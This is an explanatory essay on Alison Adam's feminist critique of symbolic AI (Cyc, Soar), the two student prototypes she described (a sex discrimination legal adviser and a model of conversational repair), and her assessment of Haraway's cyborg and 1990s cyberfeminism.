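# Alison Adam on feminist AI, cyberfeminism and the cyborg

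## The book and the question its last chapter asks

Alison Adam is a British computer scientist and historian of science. Her book *Artificial Knowing* (1998) uses feminist philosophy to examine artificial intelligence, and argues that the AI programs of its day rested on a masculine picture of what knowledge is and who has it. The first five chapters set out the theory, the history and the criticism. In the sixth, "Feminist AI projects and cyberfutures", Adam asks what someone who accepts the criticism might build. She describes two small programs by her students and weighs the hopes that feminist writers of the 1990s placed in cyborgs and computer networks. Adam called the constructive side of this work feminist AI, meaning AI whose purpose, knowledge or design draws on feminist theory.

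Adam was a lecturer in computation at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST), and had also worked as a systems analyst and a technical consultant. She was surveying expert systems for chemists in the same years that she was asking whose expertise such systems contain. *A Feminist Critique of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam, 1995) cites her 1993 article on gendered knowledge in AI and a thirty-page review from 1994, written with three colleagues, of expert systems for chromatography (a laboratory method of separating mixtures).

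### Expert systems and the theory of knowledge

Most of the book is about symbolic AI, which reasons by applying explicit rules to statements that people have entered. In the 1980s it was commonly used to build expert systems, programs that give advice in one field such as medicine or tax law. To build one, a knowledge engineer interviews a specialist, turns the answers into facts and if-then rules, and stores these in a knowledge base. A separate component, the inference engine, applies the rules to the details of a case and draws conclusions.

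These programs worked within their field but failed abruptly at its edge, a fault engineers called brittleness. Adam and Furnival (1995) recall in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity* that medical systems asked male patients whether they were pregnant. (Chloe Furnival was the student who built one of the two prototypes, a program that advised on sex discrimination law.) A human tax adviser knows at least the rudiments of social security law, but a tax program could not help with it. Standard advice to knowledge engineers was to interview a single expert, because several experts will not agree. Adam and Furnival took this as a tacit admission that the method copes badly with more than one point of view.

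Philosophers express the kind of knowledge that goes into such a program as "S knows that p", where S is the knower and p is a statement. Traditionally, S can be anybody. Feminist epistemology, the study of how gender and power affect who counts as a knower and what counts as knowledge, holds that it matters who S is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it treats knowers as situated, meaning that each has particular relations to the thing known and to other knowers, and what they know reflects their situation.

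Feminists disagree about what follows, and Adam and Furnival divided them into three camps. Feminist empiricists keep the ordinary standards of science and want scientists to apply them more strictly to remove sexist errors. Standpoint theorists, whose argument descends from Marxism, hold that oppressed groups can see through ideology and so reach a truer account of the world. Postmodern feminists give up on a single true account and stress that every observer sees from a particular position. Adam and Furnival found the empiricists too timid because they leave the masculine norm in place, and doubted that being oppressed makes anyone's description of the world more accurate. They leaned towards the postmodernists, but worried that if no one can claim universal truth, then perhaps "anything goes", which a political movement cannot accept.

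Donna Haraway, the American theorist whose cyborg appears later in Adam's chapter, answered this worry with the idea of situated knowledge. She argued that all knowledge comes from a particular place and body, and that the knower is answerable for it. She called the opposite the "god trick", which Vendramin, in *Is Artificial Intelligence Gender-Free?*, explains as the claim to see everything from nowhere in particular. Adam (2000), in *Information Systems*, adopted the moral side of the argument, that making a knowledge claim nobody can locate is irresponsible because nobody can be called to account for it. On this view, partial knowledge is still worth having and arguing over, provided that the people who hold it take responsibility for it.

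Adam argued that AI's leading programs depended on the god trick, according to *Feminist Yapay Zekâyı Şekillendirmek* (Toupin, 2025), the Turkish translation of *Shaping feminist artificial intelligence* (2023), a history of feminist AI. Her evidence came from two large American projects, Cyc and Soar.

### Cyc and the speeding ticket

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to cure the brittleness of expert systems. He reasoned that they failed because they lacked common sense, so engineers should write common sense down, fact by fact, until the program held whatever a person needs in order to understand a one-volume encyclopaedia. Some entries were trivial (if I am in Manchester, then my left foot is in Manchester). Lenat and his co-author R. V. Guha described Cyc's contents as knowledge that everybody shares, whether professor, waitress or six-year-old, and hoped that by 1999 nobody would think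 of having a computer without Cyc running on it. Cyc was first deemed ready for commercial use in 2016, according to Keyes and Creel (2022), whose essay *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* goes through Adam's critique in detail.

Adam singled out an entry stating that a driver in mid- or late-twentieth-century America is not likely to get a ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. Cyc's engineers filed this as "knowledge" rather than "belief", which meant they expected no one to dispute it, but Adam did. If gender, age, race and the type of car all affect a driver's chance of a ticket, then speed alone does not determine it, and the entry describes the experience of one sort of driver.

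Read strictly, the entry might survive this objection, because "not likely" is a loose phrase. A driver whom the police stop twice as often as others may still get away with going four miles an hour over the limit most of the time. Adam's point about the filing is harder to answer. Someone had to decide that the sentence was simply true and did not need to be attributed to anyone, and Adam describes the people who decided this as middle-class male professionals.

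The filing rules made that a general feature of the program. Entries without a belief tag belonged to a context the engineers had named "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". Where entries conflicted, the engineers had to mark at least one of them as belief, typically the minority opinion, unless they considered the whole subject inexact, as they did economics. Cyc could hold competing scientific theories if the engineers judged them to be of similar standing, but it could not represent one event as two differently placed people see it. Keyes and Creel observe that a user whose common sense differed from the builders' would have little means of contesting the result.

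Adam and Furnival took the point further than their evidence supports. Lenat and Guha had warned that "cobelieving communities" spread rumour, prejudice and superstition, and Adam and Furnival asked whether women, children and ethnic minorities might turn out to be the suspect communities. They cite no entry in Cyc that treated any of these groups this way. They also criticised the distinction between exact and inexact subjects, arguing that observation depends on theory in physics just as it does in economics. An engineer who rejects that claim still has to answer the question about the speeding ticket.

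Adam and Furnival's stronger example comes from family law. Many people assumed that children were almost always better off with their mother when parents separated. In 1994 the *Guardian* reported the case of Sharon Prost, whose former husband won custody because she "worked too hard". A knowledge base containing that assumption would have quickly needed correcting. They add that public argument over such cases shifts opinion and, in time, the law, so a program that records only consensus leaves out the process that changes it.

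### Soar and its students

Soar, which Allen Newell founded, is a general problem-solver without a large store of facts. Its name began as an acronym for State, Operator and Result. The program starts from a description of a situation, applies an operation that changes it, and searches through the resulting states for one that matches its goal. Its strategies came from close studies of human problem-solving by Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon.

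The human subjects were young male undergraduates at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Adam pointed out that the theory rested on a handful of them, all technically educated and "probably middle-class, probably white", who worked through rather artificial tasks in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Newell and Simon did not think this mattered. They regarded the students' drive towards a goal, individual way of working and biological "normality" as preconditions of rational problem-solving, so their definition of it included the features that made the sample narrow.

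Adam identified a gap in Newell and Simon's evidence. They offered a theory of human problem-solving in general but studied only a narrow sample of people, so it was up to them to show that their results applied to everyone else. The narrow sample does not prove that other people solve problems differently, and Adam had no rival experiment.

Adam also acknowledges in *The Knowing Subject in AI* (1998), the book's third chapter, that neither Cyc nor Soar was yet in much public use. Her case therefore rests on the designs and what the designers wrote about them, not on a record of harm to users. She does not accuse anyone of bad faith. In a passage that Vendramin quotes, she attributes the missing knower in symbolic AI largely to habit, since its builders followed classical philosophers, who had never thought the knower's identity worth mentioning.

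### Bodies and other people

In her fourth chapter, Adam turns from the problems with S, the knower, to those with p, the statement. Cyc's designers assumed that they could write common sense down as an enormous number of separate propositions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long argued that much of what people know does not take this form, because they acquire it by having a body and growing up in a culture among others with similar bodies. Adam agreed, and added that knowledge that is hard to write down is often knowledge that women have and use at work, so a field that recognises only propositions will rank it low or miss it.

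Her clearest illustration comes from the 2000 article, which draws on Ina Wagner's research into computer systems for nurses. Nursing depends on experience and on direct contact with the patient's body. Monitoring systems in intensive care draw attention away from that contact, and computerisation tends to impose the categories of physicians, administrators and technology suppliers on nurses' varied circumstances. This example links the loss of bodily knowledge to a specific workplace and group of people, which the argument about Cyc does not do.

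Giving the machine a body does not solve the problem either. The book's fifth chapter considers artificial life, the attempt to produce intelligence from simple simulated organisms and robots instead of written rules. According to Toupin, Adam accepted that robotics brought physical embodiment into AI but found no cultural embodiment in it. A robot may learn from bumping into walls without having grown up among people.

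The remaining part of Adam's complaint is that traditional philosophy ignores people's dependence on others. York University's *Adam's view on AI and its specific problems*, a student project, quotes the book's description of a knower who perceives the world with "no dependence on others". Adam countered this view with the work of the philosophers Annette Baier and Lorraine Code. Baier calls human beings "second persons" because each of them becomes a person through years of reliance on others, and adults go on learning most things from what others tell them. The Carnegie students had to solve their problems alone in a laboratory, with nobody to ask. This isolation was a peculiarity of the test, but it became a feature of the Soar model.

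Adam concluded that if human knowers are not self-sufficient, there is no good reason to design a program modelled on human intelligence to be self-sufficient. She extended this reasoning to blame. When an oil spill ruins a coastline, she argued, there is often no single culprit, and the members of the system that failed should take responsibility together.

Adam's argument that written rules leave out the body makes her last chapter harder to write. Both student prototypes are expert systems, which rely on such rules, so she must explain why feminists should write them.

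### A course between two temptations

Most philosophical critics of AI before Adam had asked whether a machine could be intelligent. Adam and Furnival ask instead whether people can accept and use such systems in their working lives, and whether the systems reinforce existing power. Systems can be better or worse by these standards, so this kind of criticism leaves room for building them.

Adam thought criticism was easier than thinking through how feminist theory could inform AI research, which she called "the more difficult task". She hoped to avoid both a "nothing changes" pessimism and a "gushingly unrealistic" vision of a "fabulous feminist future". A pessimist would see no point in building anything, while an enthusiast would see no need to ask who pays for it, who uses it and what it leaves out.

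Her ambition was also modest in that, as Toupin notes, she was looking for ways AI could learn from feminist theory and serve feminist projects, not offering a successor to AI. Standpoint theorists had promised a "successor science", and Adam and Furnival had replied that the concept was not enough and that they wanted to see examples. Two years after the book, Adam was similarly cautious about information systems in general. She thought it unrealistic, at least for the present, to expect feminist epistemology to supply a complete alternative.

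The phrase "feminist AI" is a little older than the book. The earliest use that Toupin found is in the conclusion of Adam's 1995 article "Artificial Intelligence and Women's Knowledge", where Adam named two ways forward, which were to use conventional AI for feminist ends and for feminism to involve itself in AI. The 1998 chapter was the first to treat the idea at length. Kirkup (2000) reprinted it in *The gendered cyborg*, a reader published with the Open University that also contains Haraway's manifesto for cyborgs. There it directly follows "On the matrix", an essay by the cyberfeminist Sadie Plant that shows the kind of optimism Adam questioned.

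## Two prototypes: a legal adviser and a model of conversation

Chloe Furnival wrote her prototype legal adviser in 1993 as part of a master's degree in computation at UMIST. FAPESP's *Ariadne Chloe Mary Furnival*, her profile at the São Paulo state research foundation, lists earlier degrees in American studies and comparative literature, and gives her birthplace as England and her present field as information science. Toupin, however, calls her a Brazilian computer scientist. She now teaches at a Brazilian university.

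Descriptions of the program's subject differ too. Keyes and Creel mistakenly write that it advised people on the law on injuries they had suffered. Adam and Furnival's 1995 article about the program has "Sex Discrimination Legislation System" in its title and discusses the UK's Sex Discrimination Act of 1975. Toupin gets the subject right and describes the intended users as women on low incomes who could not get a lawyer. Adam and Furnival describe the users more broadly, as "women and men" with little or no understanding of the law.

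### Why a legal adviser

In Britain in the early 1990s, trade union members who suspected discrimination could ask their union for help. Others could try a Citizens Advice Bureau, which gives free advice on almost anything, or the Equal Opportunities Commission, the public body responsible for the Act. The bureaux had more enquiries than they could handle, and the Commission had only four regional offices. Adam and Furnival wanted to put the program in public libraries, advice bureaux and Job Centres, where people could use it without an appointment or a fee.

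The law was also hard to use. The person complaining had to prove the case. For direct discrimination, a woman had to show that her employer had treated her less favourably than he would have treated a man in the same circumstances. Indirect discrimination meant that a rule applied to everyone but set a condition she could not meet because of her sex. Adam and Furnival, following the legal theorist J. E. Grbich, objected that both tests measure a woman against a man's working life. A woman may feel that her trouble comes from her manager's power over her, but to win she has to present it as a comparison with a man.

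They therefore saw the program's main job as translation. Their model was the Forms Helper, part of an earlier project to help people deal with the Department of Social Security. Many people on low incomes did not claim benefits they were entitled to, partly because claiming was complicated. The Forms Helper led them through the paperwork, and a companion program gave advice in a dialogue that either the user or the computer could steer. Both programs translated the claimant's account of the problem into the department's language, and the department's answer back into the claimant's. Furnival's program was meant to do the same for people who had a grievance but had never read the relevant statute.

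This helps the user but does not answer Grbich's complaint, because the program helps a woman fit her story to the Act, which Grbich thought she should not have to do. Adam and Furnival accepted this limit, writing that winning a case still depended on the existing legal order, however feminist the system might be.

### Past cases instead of a prediction

Furnival wrote the program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer tries to prove a conclusion from them. The choice was unsurprising, since Robert Kowalski's group at Imperial College had used Prolog to formalise the British Nationality Act. According to the retrospective *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, people in the UK came to treat Prolog as the standard language for legal expert systems.

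According to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, a Prolog program of this type starts with the conclusion, for example that a person is a citizen, and works backwards to the conditions that would make it true. It may settle a condition by applying another rule, looking up a stored fact, doing a calculation or asking the user. When it has established every condition, it has proved the conclusion.

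The same procedure can be applied to a dispute, and according to Keyes and Creel the most common legal expert systems of the time evaluated whether a case would succeed. Furnival's program did not. The user built up the features of the case in a dialogue with the program, which then retrieved matching past cases and advised the user on what to do next. The user decided whether to go ahead.

In an invented example, a woman packs orders in a warehouse three days a week. Her employer refuses to make her a supervisor because supervisors must work full time, which she cannot do while her children are small. A conventional system would try to prove indirect discrimination from her answers about each condition: whether the rule applies to everyone, whether far fewer women than men can comply with it, and whether the employer is unable to justify it. She does not know how the employer would justify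 it, so the program cannot establish the last condition and reports that her claim will probably fail.

Furnival's program would collect much the same details. It might then show her two earlier disputes about full-time work, one that the employee won and one that the employee lost because the employer proved that the job needed somebody there every day. It might also suggest that she ask her employer for reasons and take the reply to an advice bureau. She would leave knowing which fact could decide her case, and the program would not have told her to drop it.

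Other researchers in AI and law were already working on systems that reasoned from precedents, so case retrieval was not a feminist invention. Adam and Furnival drew from feminist theory a view about who should get the cases and who should decide. Keyes and Creel point out that the design treats the user as a knower whose own judgement contributes to the assessment of her case.

Adam and Furnival also had a practical reason for designing the program to give limited help and then send the user to a human expert. The sociologist Harry Collins and two colleagues argued in 1986 that an expert system works only for users who share the expert's background, because they supply what the expert left unsaid. A member of the public using the program in a library cannot do this. The alternative was to keep adding knowledge to the program, as Cyc's engineers did, but Collins doubted that this could ever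 close the gap.

Lawyers spend much of their training learning to decide whether two cases are alike in the ways that matter, and the design leaves that task to people chosen for their lack of training. The decision is also not entirely theirs, because somebody had to pick the features that the program used for matching. A circumstance missing from that list could not bring up a case, however important it was to the user. The store of precedents also leaves out everyone who gave up before reaching a hearing. Referral to an adviser reduces these problems, but it sends people back to the same overloaded bureaux.

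### Encouragement and false hope

Adam and Furnival wanted the program to be a "feminist" mediator rather than a neutral one. They borrowed from the legal scholar Carol Smart the idea of redefining events, so that what a manager calls "harmless flirtation" becomes "sexual harassment". The program might help a user who had only a vague suspicion, and worried that her evidence was "too subjective", to state her complaint in legal terms.

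They thought encouragement mattered because many women hesitate to complain. They support this with a passage from a book on women's self-esteem by Linda Sanford and Mary Ellen Donovan, which argues that women's upbringing leaves many of them unable to recognise when someone is violating their rights, or unwilling to make trouble about it. This is thin evidence for a design decision, because it does not come from a study of people with discrimination claims, who might have held back for other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs.

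Adam and Furnival wanted to encourage users, but they also considered it unfair to offer hope of redress in a hopeless case. They tried to balance the two concerns by showing past cases, which probably works better than a prediction if the user sees defeats as well as victories. But the program has already described her experience as harassment, and a tribunal may disagree. The more confidence the program gives users, the more important it is that the cases it shows are representative.

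Many of the intended users had never used a computer. Toupin reports that Adam and Furnival asked how to make such a system unthreatening to low-income women without that experience, and how to take account of race and class as well as gender. Putting the machine in a library, where staff can help, partly answers the first question. The second is harder for a program about one statute. Britain dealt with racial discrimination in a separate Act, so the system would have covered only half the complaint of a Black woman who thought her employer had passed her over because of both her race and her sex.

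Toupin also writes that the program drew on a database of feminist case law. In their own article, Adam and Furnival say only that it retrieves "past cases", and that feminist jurisprudence was the body of theory they used to think about the design. They declined to claim that they had built the system according to feminist principles, since nobody had yet worked out what such principles would be for an expert system. They called it a beginning that might inspire other projects.

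### Scott's model of conversation

Maureen Scott, another of Adam's students, wrote a program that dealt with misunderstandings between women and men, a subject with no statutes and no recognised experts.

When people talk, they constantly notice and fix small misunderstandings. One speaker asks which Tuesday the other means, or sees a puzzled face and rephrases the point. Linguists call this conversational repair. Scott started from the premise that women do most of it in conversations with men. If so, women have had more practice at repair than men, and the designers of a program meant to handle misunderstandings should learn from them.

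Knowledge engineers usually interviewed someone with a title, such as a consultant physician or a tax accountant. Scott treated women as the experts on repair and, according to Toupin, used the same interview technique with feminists to obtain the program's knowledge. The field would not normally have thought of them as experts. Keyes and Creel also see the project as a correction to linguistics, because the standard accounts of conversation rested mostly on how white men talk.

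Toupin explains the program's premise and where its knowledge came from, but gives none of its rules and no sample of its output. The following example therefore only illustrates the idea, and the program may have worked differently. A woman and a man who work together have a report to finish. At half past five she says that it is getting late, as a way of asking for help, but he misses the request, agrees that it is late and puts on his coat.

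A simple conventional program that took the sentences literally would find nothing wrong with this exchange, since she made a statement about the time and he accepted it. A program based on Scott's premise would have a rule that a remark about time, made over unfinished work, may be a request. It would point out that they could have understood the remark differently, and suggest that he ask whether she wants him to stay. Without the program, she would have had to notice the problem and try again. The design, on this reading, is meant to help a man learn to do some of the repair himself.

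### Whose speech the model describes

The obvious objection to Scott's premise is that it is essentialist, because it assumes all women share a fixed nature or way of speaking. Feminists had spent decades arguing against such claims, which employers and others had used to explain why women suited some jobs and not others. A program with rules about how women talk could look like a more flattering version of the same stereotype.

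Adam acknowledges the problem in a passage of *Artificial Knowing* that Keyes and Creel quote, where she says that the model is "a white, middle-class, Anglo-American English one" and probably does not even fit New York Jewish speech. The example is well chosen because people in some communities talk over one another to show interest, and a program that treated overlapping speech as a breakdown would try to repair a conversation that was going well.

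Her reply answers the strict form of the charge, because "Women in this group do most of the repair" is a claim about habits and does not require women to share a common nature. A researcher could check it by recording conversations and counting the repairs. The habit might come from differences in power. People who depend on someone else's goodwill have more to lose from a misunderstanding, so they have more reason to repair it. If so, a junior male clerk would do the repairing when he talks to a female director, and the rules should refer to rank as well as sex.

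The reply helps less with the evidence. Feminists have already thought about gender and talk, so they are not representative of women, even of white middle-class women, and when an interviewer asks them who does the repair, they may repeat a theory they already hold. People are also not very good at describing how they speak, which is why linguists prefer recordings. Scott's model generalised from a narrow group, as Soar had, though Adam at least said which group it was.

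In her later slides for a talk, *Shaping Feminist Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Toupin leaves out Adam's qualification and presents the program as supporting communication between people of different backgrounds, including race, class and ability. Such a system would be far more ambitious than the one Adam describes, which she doubted would work for Jewish speakers in New York. Adam's account of its scope is the safer one, since she supervised the work.

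Limiting the model to one group does not remove a further difficulty. If women do most of the work of keeping conversations going, it is not clear that a feminist program should copy them. Recording the skill gives credit for work that usually goes unnoticed, but it could also make this division of work look natural, particularly if the rules were used as advice for women on how to manage men. Much depends on who receives the program's suggestions. Adam worried that both prototypes might reproduce the social order they started from.

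### No money and no users

Neither program got beyond a student dissertation. Adam wrote that projects like these did not attract research funding, and that students often had to fit them into final-year undergraduate or master's work. Toupin describes Adam's frustration that feminist AI did not spread beyond her own laboratory because few funding bodies and universities took an interest. A master's student has a few months, enough time to write a prototype but hardly enough to install it in a Job Centre, keep its case law up to date and see what happens to its users.

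Adam and Furnival regretted that a lack of time and resources had kept them from testing the legal adviser on a wider population. Toupin adds that nobody ever put it into service, and mentions no trial of Scott's program. There is no known test of either prototype with its intended users.

This leaves the legal adviser's central design choice unexamined. Adam and Furnival expected that past cases would give users confidence without misleading them, but a frightened user might give up after seeing one lost case, and a hopeful one might notice only the successful cases. They could have run a small trial, showing some visitors to an advice bureau the matching cases and others a prediction, then asking an experienced adviser how realistic each group's expectations were. Scott's program needed a more basic check, which was to run it on recorded conversations and ask both speakers whether it had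 found the misunderstandings they remembered.

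## The cyborg and cyberfeminism: what Adam accepted and what she doubted

Furnival and Scott each wrote a small program for a specific purpose. Other feminists of the 1990s expected far more from computers, and Adam discussed their hopes in the same chapter. Those hopes came partly from Donna Haraway's essay on the cyborg and partly from cyberfeminism, a mixture of art, theory and activism that linked women's liberation to computers and networks.

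### Haraway's cyborg

Haraway published her "Manifesto for Cyborgs" in 1985 and revised it as *A Cyborg Manifesto* for a book in 1991. She had a doctorate in biology and wrote as a socialist feminist when the American military was spending heavily on electronic command systems and electronics companies were hiring young women in Asia to make chips. Haraway (1991) defined a cyborg as "a hybrid of machine and organism" and placed it in social reality as well as in fiction. She wrote that modern medicine was full of cyborgs, and so was everyday life, because everyone who lived among these machines had become one.

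Haraway thought that three boundaries had broken down by the late twentieth century. Biologists had found no ability, such as language or tool use, that convincingly separates humans from animals. The line between organisms and machines had blurred because machines had begun to look self-directed, while biologists were describing organisms as systems of coded information. Microelectronics had also blurred the line between physical and non-physical things, since the devices were tiny and handled only signals. But Haraway wrote that these clean, portable machines were also "a matter of immense human pain in Detroit and Singapore".

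Boundaries mattered to her because people had used pairs such as mind and body, culture and nature, or man and woman to justify ruling over those assigned to the second half of each pair. If nature does not fix a boundary, people draw it and are responsible for where they draw it.

Haraway used "irony" to mean holding two incompatible views together because both are true. A world of cyborgs might complete the military's control of the planet. It might also be a world in which people no longer fear their kinship with animals and machines, or feel they need a single fixed identity. She wanted feminists to keep both possibilities in view. She called cyborgs "the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism", but added that such offspring are often unfaithful to their origins.

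Much of the essay is about work. Haraway used Richard Gordon's term "homework economy" to describe how conditions once typical of women's jobs, such as insecurity and irregular hours, were spreading to men. She argued that new technology made this reorganisation possible but did not cause it. Her real-life cyborgs included village women from Southeast Asia who worked for Japanese and American electronics firms. She also wanted feminists to prioritise organising women in paid work, and named an American office workers' union as an example.

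She proposed that these women unite through "affinity, not identity", meaning a coalition that people join by choice. In her view, being female does not naturally bind people together, and white feminists had used the category "woman" in ways that left others out. One of her examples of such a coalition was the Livermore Action Group, which campaigned against weapons laboratories and had witches, engineers, Christians and Leninists among its members.

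In this essay, Haraway called the cyborg a political myth, which she hoped would change how feminists pictured themselves and their allies. She did not intend the essay as a design for a machine, and it could not be used as one. The cyborgs of novels and films are usually individual artificial beings. Steffensen, in *Decoding Perversity*, counts robots, androids and replicants among them and takes Frankenstein's patchwork monster as the prototype. Haraway mentioned the replicant Rachel in *Blade Runner* as an image of a culture's fear and love of its machines. But she contrasted her own cyborg with Frankenstein's monster, who hoped his maker would give him a mate. Her cyborg does not want to join a family or become whole.

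Haraway asked why our bodies should "end at the skin" and called the machine "an aspect of our embodiment". On her account a tool extends the body, so her idea also differs from the hope of leaving the body behind, which some readers later attached to it. She warned against a self "untied at last from all dependency, a man in space", which is very close to the self-sufficient knower that Adam found in AI.

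Haraway was less encouraging about expert systems, the technology that Adam's students used. She associated them with a new kind of control, in which managers treat people as components of a system. But her remark about unfaithful offspring suggests a defence of Furnival's legal adviser, because an employee who used it to challenge her manager would be turning expert systems against the sort of organisation that usually pays for them.

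### Plant's revolt of the goods

The word "cyberfeminism" dates from the early 1990s. According to a study guide from Perlego, an online library, the British philosopher Sadie Plant and the Australian artists' group VNS Matrix coined it independently at about the same time. VNS Matrix, which worked in Adelaide, issued *A Cyberfeminist Manifesto for the 21st Century* in 1991. Plant writes in *Zeros and Ones* that the manifesto appeared on an Australian billboard. Wajcman (2004) used its best-known line, "the clitoris is a direct line to the matrix", as a section title in *TechnoFeminism*.

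"Matrix" is a name for cyberspace in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* and also the Latin word for womb. In a passage that Paasonen (1998) quotes, Plant used both meanings to connect the network with the female body. The pun was part of a larger argument about ownership, history and control.

Plant started from the claim that men have treated women and machines alike, as goods to own and use. Women also had a long history with computing, which she linked to weaving in her 1995 essay "The Future Looms". Charles Babbage designed his Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he never finished, to be programmed with punched cards, an idea he took from looms that used them to set patterns. Ada Lovelace wrote the most famous account of what the machine could do. Plant wrote that women "have been the simulators, assemblers, and programmers of the digital machines", a line the American artist Faith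 Wilding quotes in *Where is Feminism in Cyberfeminism?* (1998).

She concluded that the owners would lose control. She defined cyberfeminism as "a dispersed, distributed emergence" of links among women and computers, and included "connectionist nets", programs that learn by adjusting many connections between simple units instead of following written rules. Nobody directs such a network from the centre. As more women and machines connect, the men who used to direct each of them separately can no longer do so. Caroline Bassett, whom Wilding also quotes, summarised this as "a revolt of the chattels". No party has to plan the revolt, and women do not have to wait for men to share their machines.

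Plant's argument has much in its favor. Feminists who regarded technology as men's business risked leaving it to men, and she gave women a history in computing and a reason to enjoy it. Her picture of many connected parts with no central author is also nearly the opposite of Cyc, whose engineers decided what counted as common knowledge, an approach both she and Adam opposed.

### Bodies, politics and the word "women"

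Adam wrote about cyberfeminism in a 1997 essay, "What Should We Do with Cyberfeminism?", in her 1998 book, and in "The Ethical Dimension of Cyberfeminism", which appeared in the 2002 anthology *Reload*. She had already adopted Haraway's view that people who claim knowledge are accountable for the position they speak from, and she shared Haraway's interest in embodiment.

Adam (2002), in *Gender / Body / Machine*, asks whether any model of AI can include gender in its design. She draws on research into how people form categories, and on anthropologists' accounts of bodily experience, to explain how theories of objective knowledge came to omit the body. She finds that this work describes the omission in detail but does little to explain why it happened. In her view, feminist philosophers explain it more convincingly because they examine the links between women, knowledge and the body. The usual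 feminist explanation is that philosophers ranked mind above body and associated the body with women, who did most of the work of caring for it.

Adam's reasoning counts against the hope of a bodiless life online. If theorists ignored the body partly because they associated it with women, people who celebrate escaping from it accept the same ranking of mind above body. They also overlook the work of caring for bodies, since someone still has to cook dinner for a woman who spends the evening as a man in an online game. This objection doesn't apply to Haraway's cyborg, which has a body and often a badly paid job.

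Adam's argument ties women to bodily knowledge, so it can become essentialist, just as Scott's premise could. A student writing in York University's *Weaknesses on Adams analysis of AI* complains that Adam reinforced the idea that women are nurturers by faulting artificial-life robots for not caring for bodies or children. The student's paraphrase is somewhat hostile, and saying that robots do not look after anyone does not imply that women should. Still, Adam's argument is safer as a claim about who does the caring now.

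Adam's political doubts are clearest in her later work on life online. In her 2005 book, *Gender, ethics and information technology*, she asks why most hackers and cyberstalkers are men and most victims of cyberstalking are women. She also criticises two habits in writing about networks. One is technological determinism, the belief that technology brings about social change by itself. The other is a liberalism that treats people online as already equal and leaves ethics to a kind of free market. She worried in particular that the traditional division between public and private life, which had kept women in their place at home, might spread to the Internet.

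The charge of determinism fits Plant better than Haraway. Haraway wrote that new technology had not caused the changes she described, and she looked for unions and campaigns that could respond to them. The revolt Plant describes comes from the growth of the network itself. Her account is close to the "gushingly unrealistic" future that Adam hoped to avoid, because if connection alone will free women, nobody needs to ask who owns the network.

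Adam insisted that the rules in Scott's program described white, middle-class speakers of one kind of English. That caution also raises the question of which women are in Plant's alliance. Plant put assemblers and programmers in one list, but a woman who solders circuit boards and a woman who writes software differ greatly in pay and in what they can refuse to do, and Lovelace was a countess. Plant could answer, correctly, that they all worked on machines that men owned, but the assembler might have more in common with the man beside her on the line, whom Haraway's coalition could include.

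### What happened online

Some cyberfeminists predicted that people would escape gender online because nobody could see their bodies. In *Cyberfeminism*, the American linguist Kira Hall (1996) tested this against what women were writing online. She compared the ideas of the editors of *Future Sex*, a magazine of computer-themed erotica, with messages on SAPPHO, a women-only discussion list that had up to 400 subscribers. She called the editors' outlook liberal cyberfeminism and the outlook on SAPPHO radical cyberfeminism.

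Some of Adam's evidence supports the optimists. When she asked several women's lists about playing other identities online, more than thirty women replied enthusiastically. One of them, a lesbian, had played several men, a bisexual woman and a seal. But players have only words to convince others, so they have to write the way others expect their characters to write. To leave her own gender behind, another woman had to adopt a stereotype of gay men, and she demonstrated her character with camp endearments, a remark about somebody's terrible outfit and a lot of emphasis.

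Hall also collected evidence of conflict. The linguists Susan Herring and Laurel Sutton had found that men silenced women even in online discussions of feminism, for example by ignoring the topics that women introduced. In 1993 the journalist Julian Dibbell described an attack in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. A player called Mr Bungle used a program to make women's characters appear to perform sexual acts without their players' permission. Hall argued that such hostility was driving women to separate lists, where they developed a deliberately feminine way of writing. She concluded that people exaggerated gender online instead of dropping it.

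Hall's gender-shifters were volunteers, and her material comes from the text-only services of the early 1990s, so it cannot show how common either experience was. It does refute the claim that hiding bodies removes gender. It does not refute Plant's argument, because her alliance of women and machines does not depend on anonymity. But Plant's forecast is about who will lose control in the long run, and it is hard to say what would count against it. Adam's later questions about cyberstalking, which concern the sort of harm Hall found, can be answered.

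The women on SAPPHO wanted their own list so they could talk without harassment. This might have disappointed Haraway, who called the feminist dream of a common language "a totalizing and imperialist one". But a group can want its own list without claiming to speak for all women, and Haraway's idea of affinity allows for this.

### Who does the rebelling

Wilding criticised cyberfeminism as a participant. In 1997 she spent eight days with almost forty women at the First Cyberfeminist International in Kassel, Germany. They argued about whether to define the word, and wrote "100 Anti-theses" listing only what cyberfeminism was not. Wilding enjoyed the joke but thought it useless for organising. She suspected that some of the women avoided a definition because they feared political quarrels, or wanted to distance themselves from 1970s feminists while using many of their methods.

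She also questioned Plant's account, asking why so few women led the computer industry, and why female programmers were still a small minority, if women had done so much of the work of building and programming computers. Lovelace's achievement had not changed the position of the women who came after her. Wilding thought Plant was wrong to treat machines as the rebels: "It is people who can become politicized, not machines". Her example was the Zamir network, which linked peace activists in Croatia, Serbia, Slovenia and Bosnia by e-mail, through host computers in Germany, after war broke out in Yugoslavia. The network was useful because people with a political purpose had set it up.

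Plant's later defenders reply, with some justification, that critics dismissed her too quickly. The first major anthology of cyberfeminist essays, published in 1999, barely mentioned her except to say that libertarian approaches like hers "work only for the privileged". A 2002 collection mentioned an early wave of writers who celebrated women's affinity with machines, but concentrated on the more critical writers who followed. Plant also has an answer to Wilding's question. Counting the women in leadership assumes that somebody must be in charge, and Plant was predicting that eventually nobody would be. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't help women programmers who are being denied promotion now.

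Thirty years later, most critics still do not share Plant's view. The Institute of Network Cultures (2026) judges that the dominant criticism of networked technology is now even further from her optimism than earlier objections were. This makes it seem less likely that Plant was describing a change that was about to happen, though it does not settle the matter in Adam's favour, because the critics could all be wrong.

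Not everyone who used the word "cyberfeminism" shared Plant's view of it. The sociologist Jessie Daniels prefers the plural "cyberfeminisms", and reports a distinction between an old, utopian kind and a new kind that confronts power from below. Paasonen (2014), in *Revisiting cyberfeminism*, offers a broader definition, the feminist appropriation of information and computer technology in practice and theory. By that definition, Furnival's legal adviser is a cyberfeminist project and Adam is a cyberfeminist despite her doubts.

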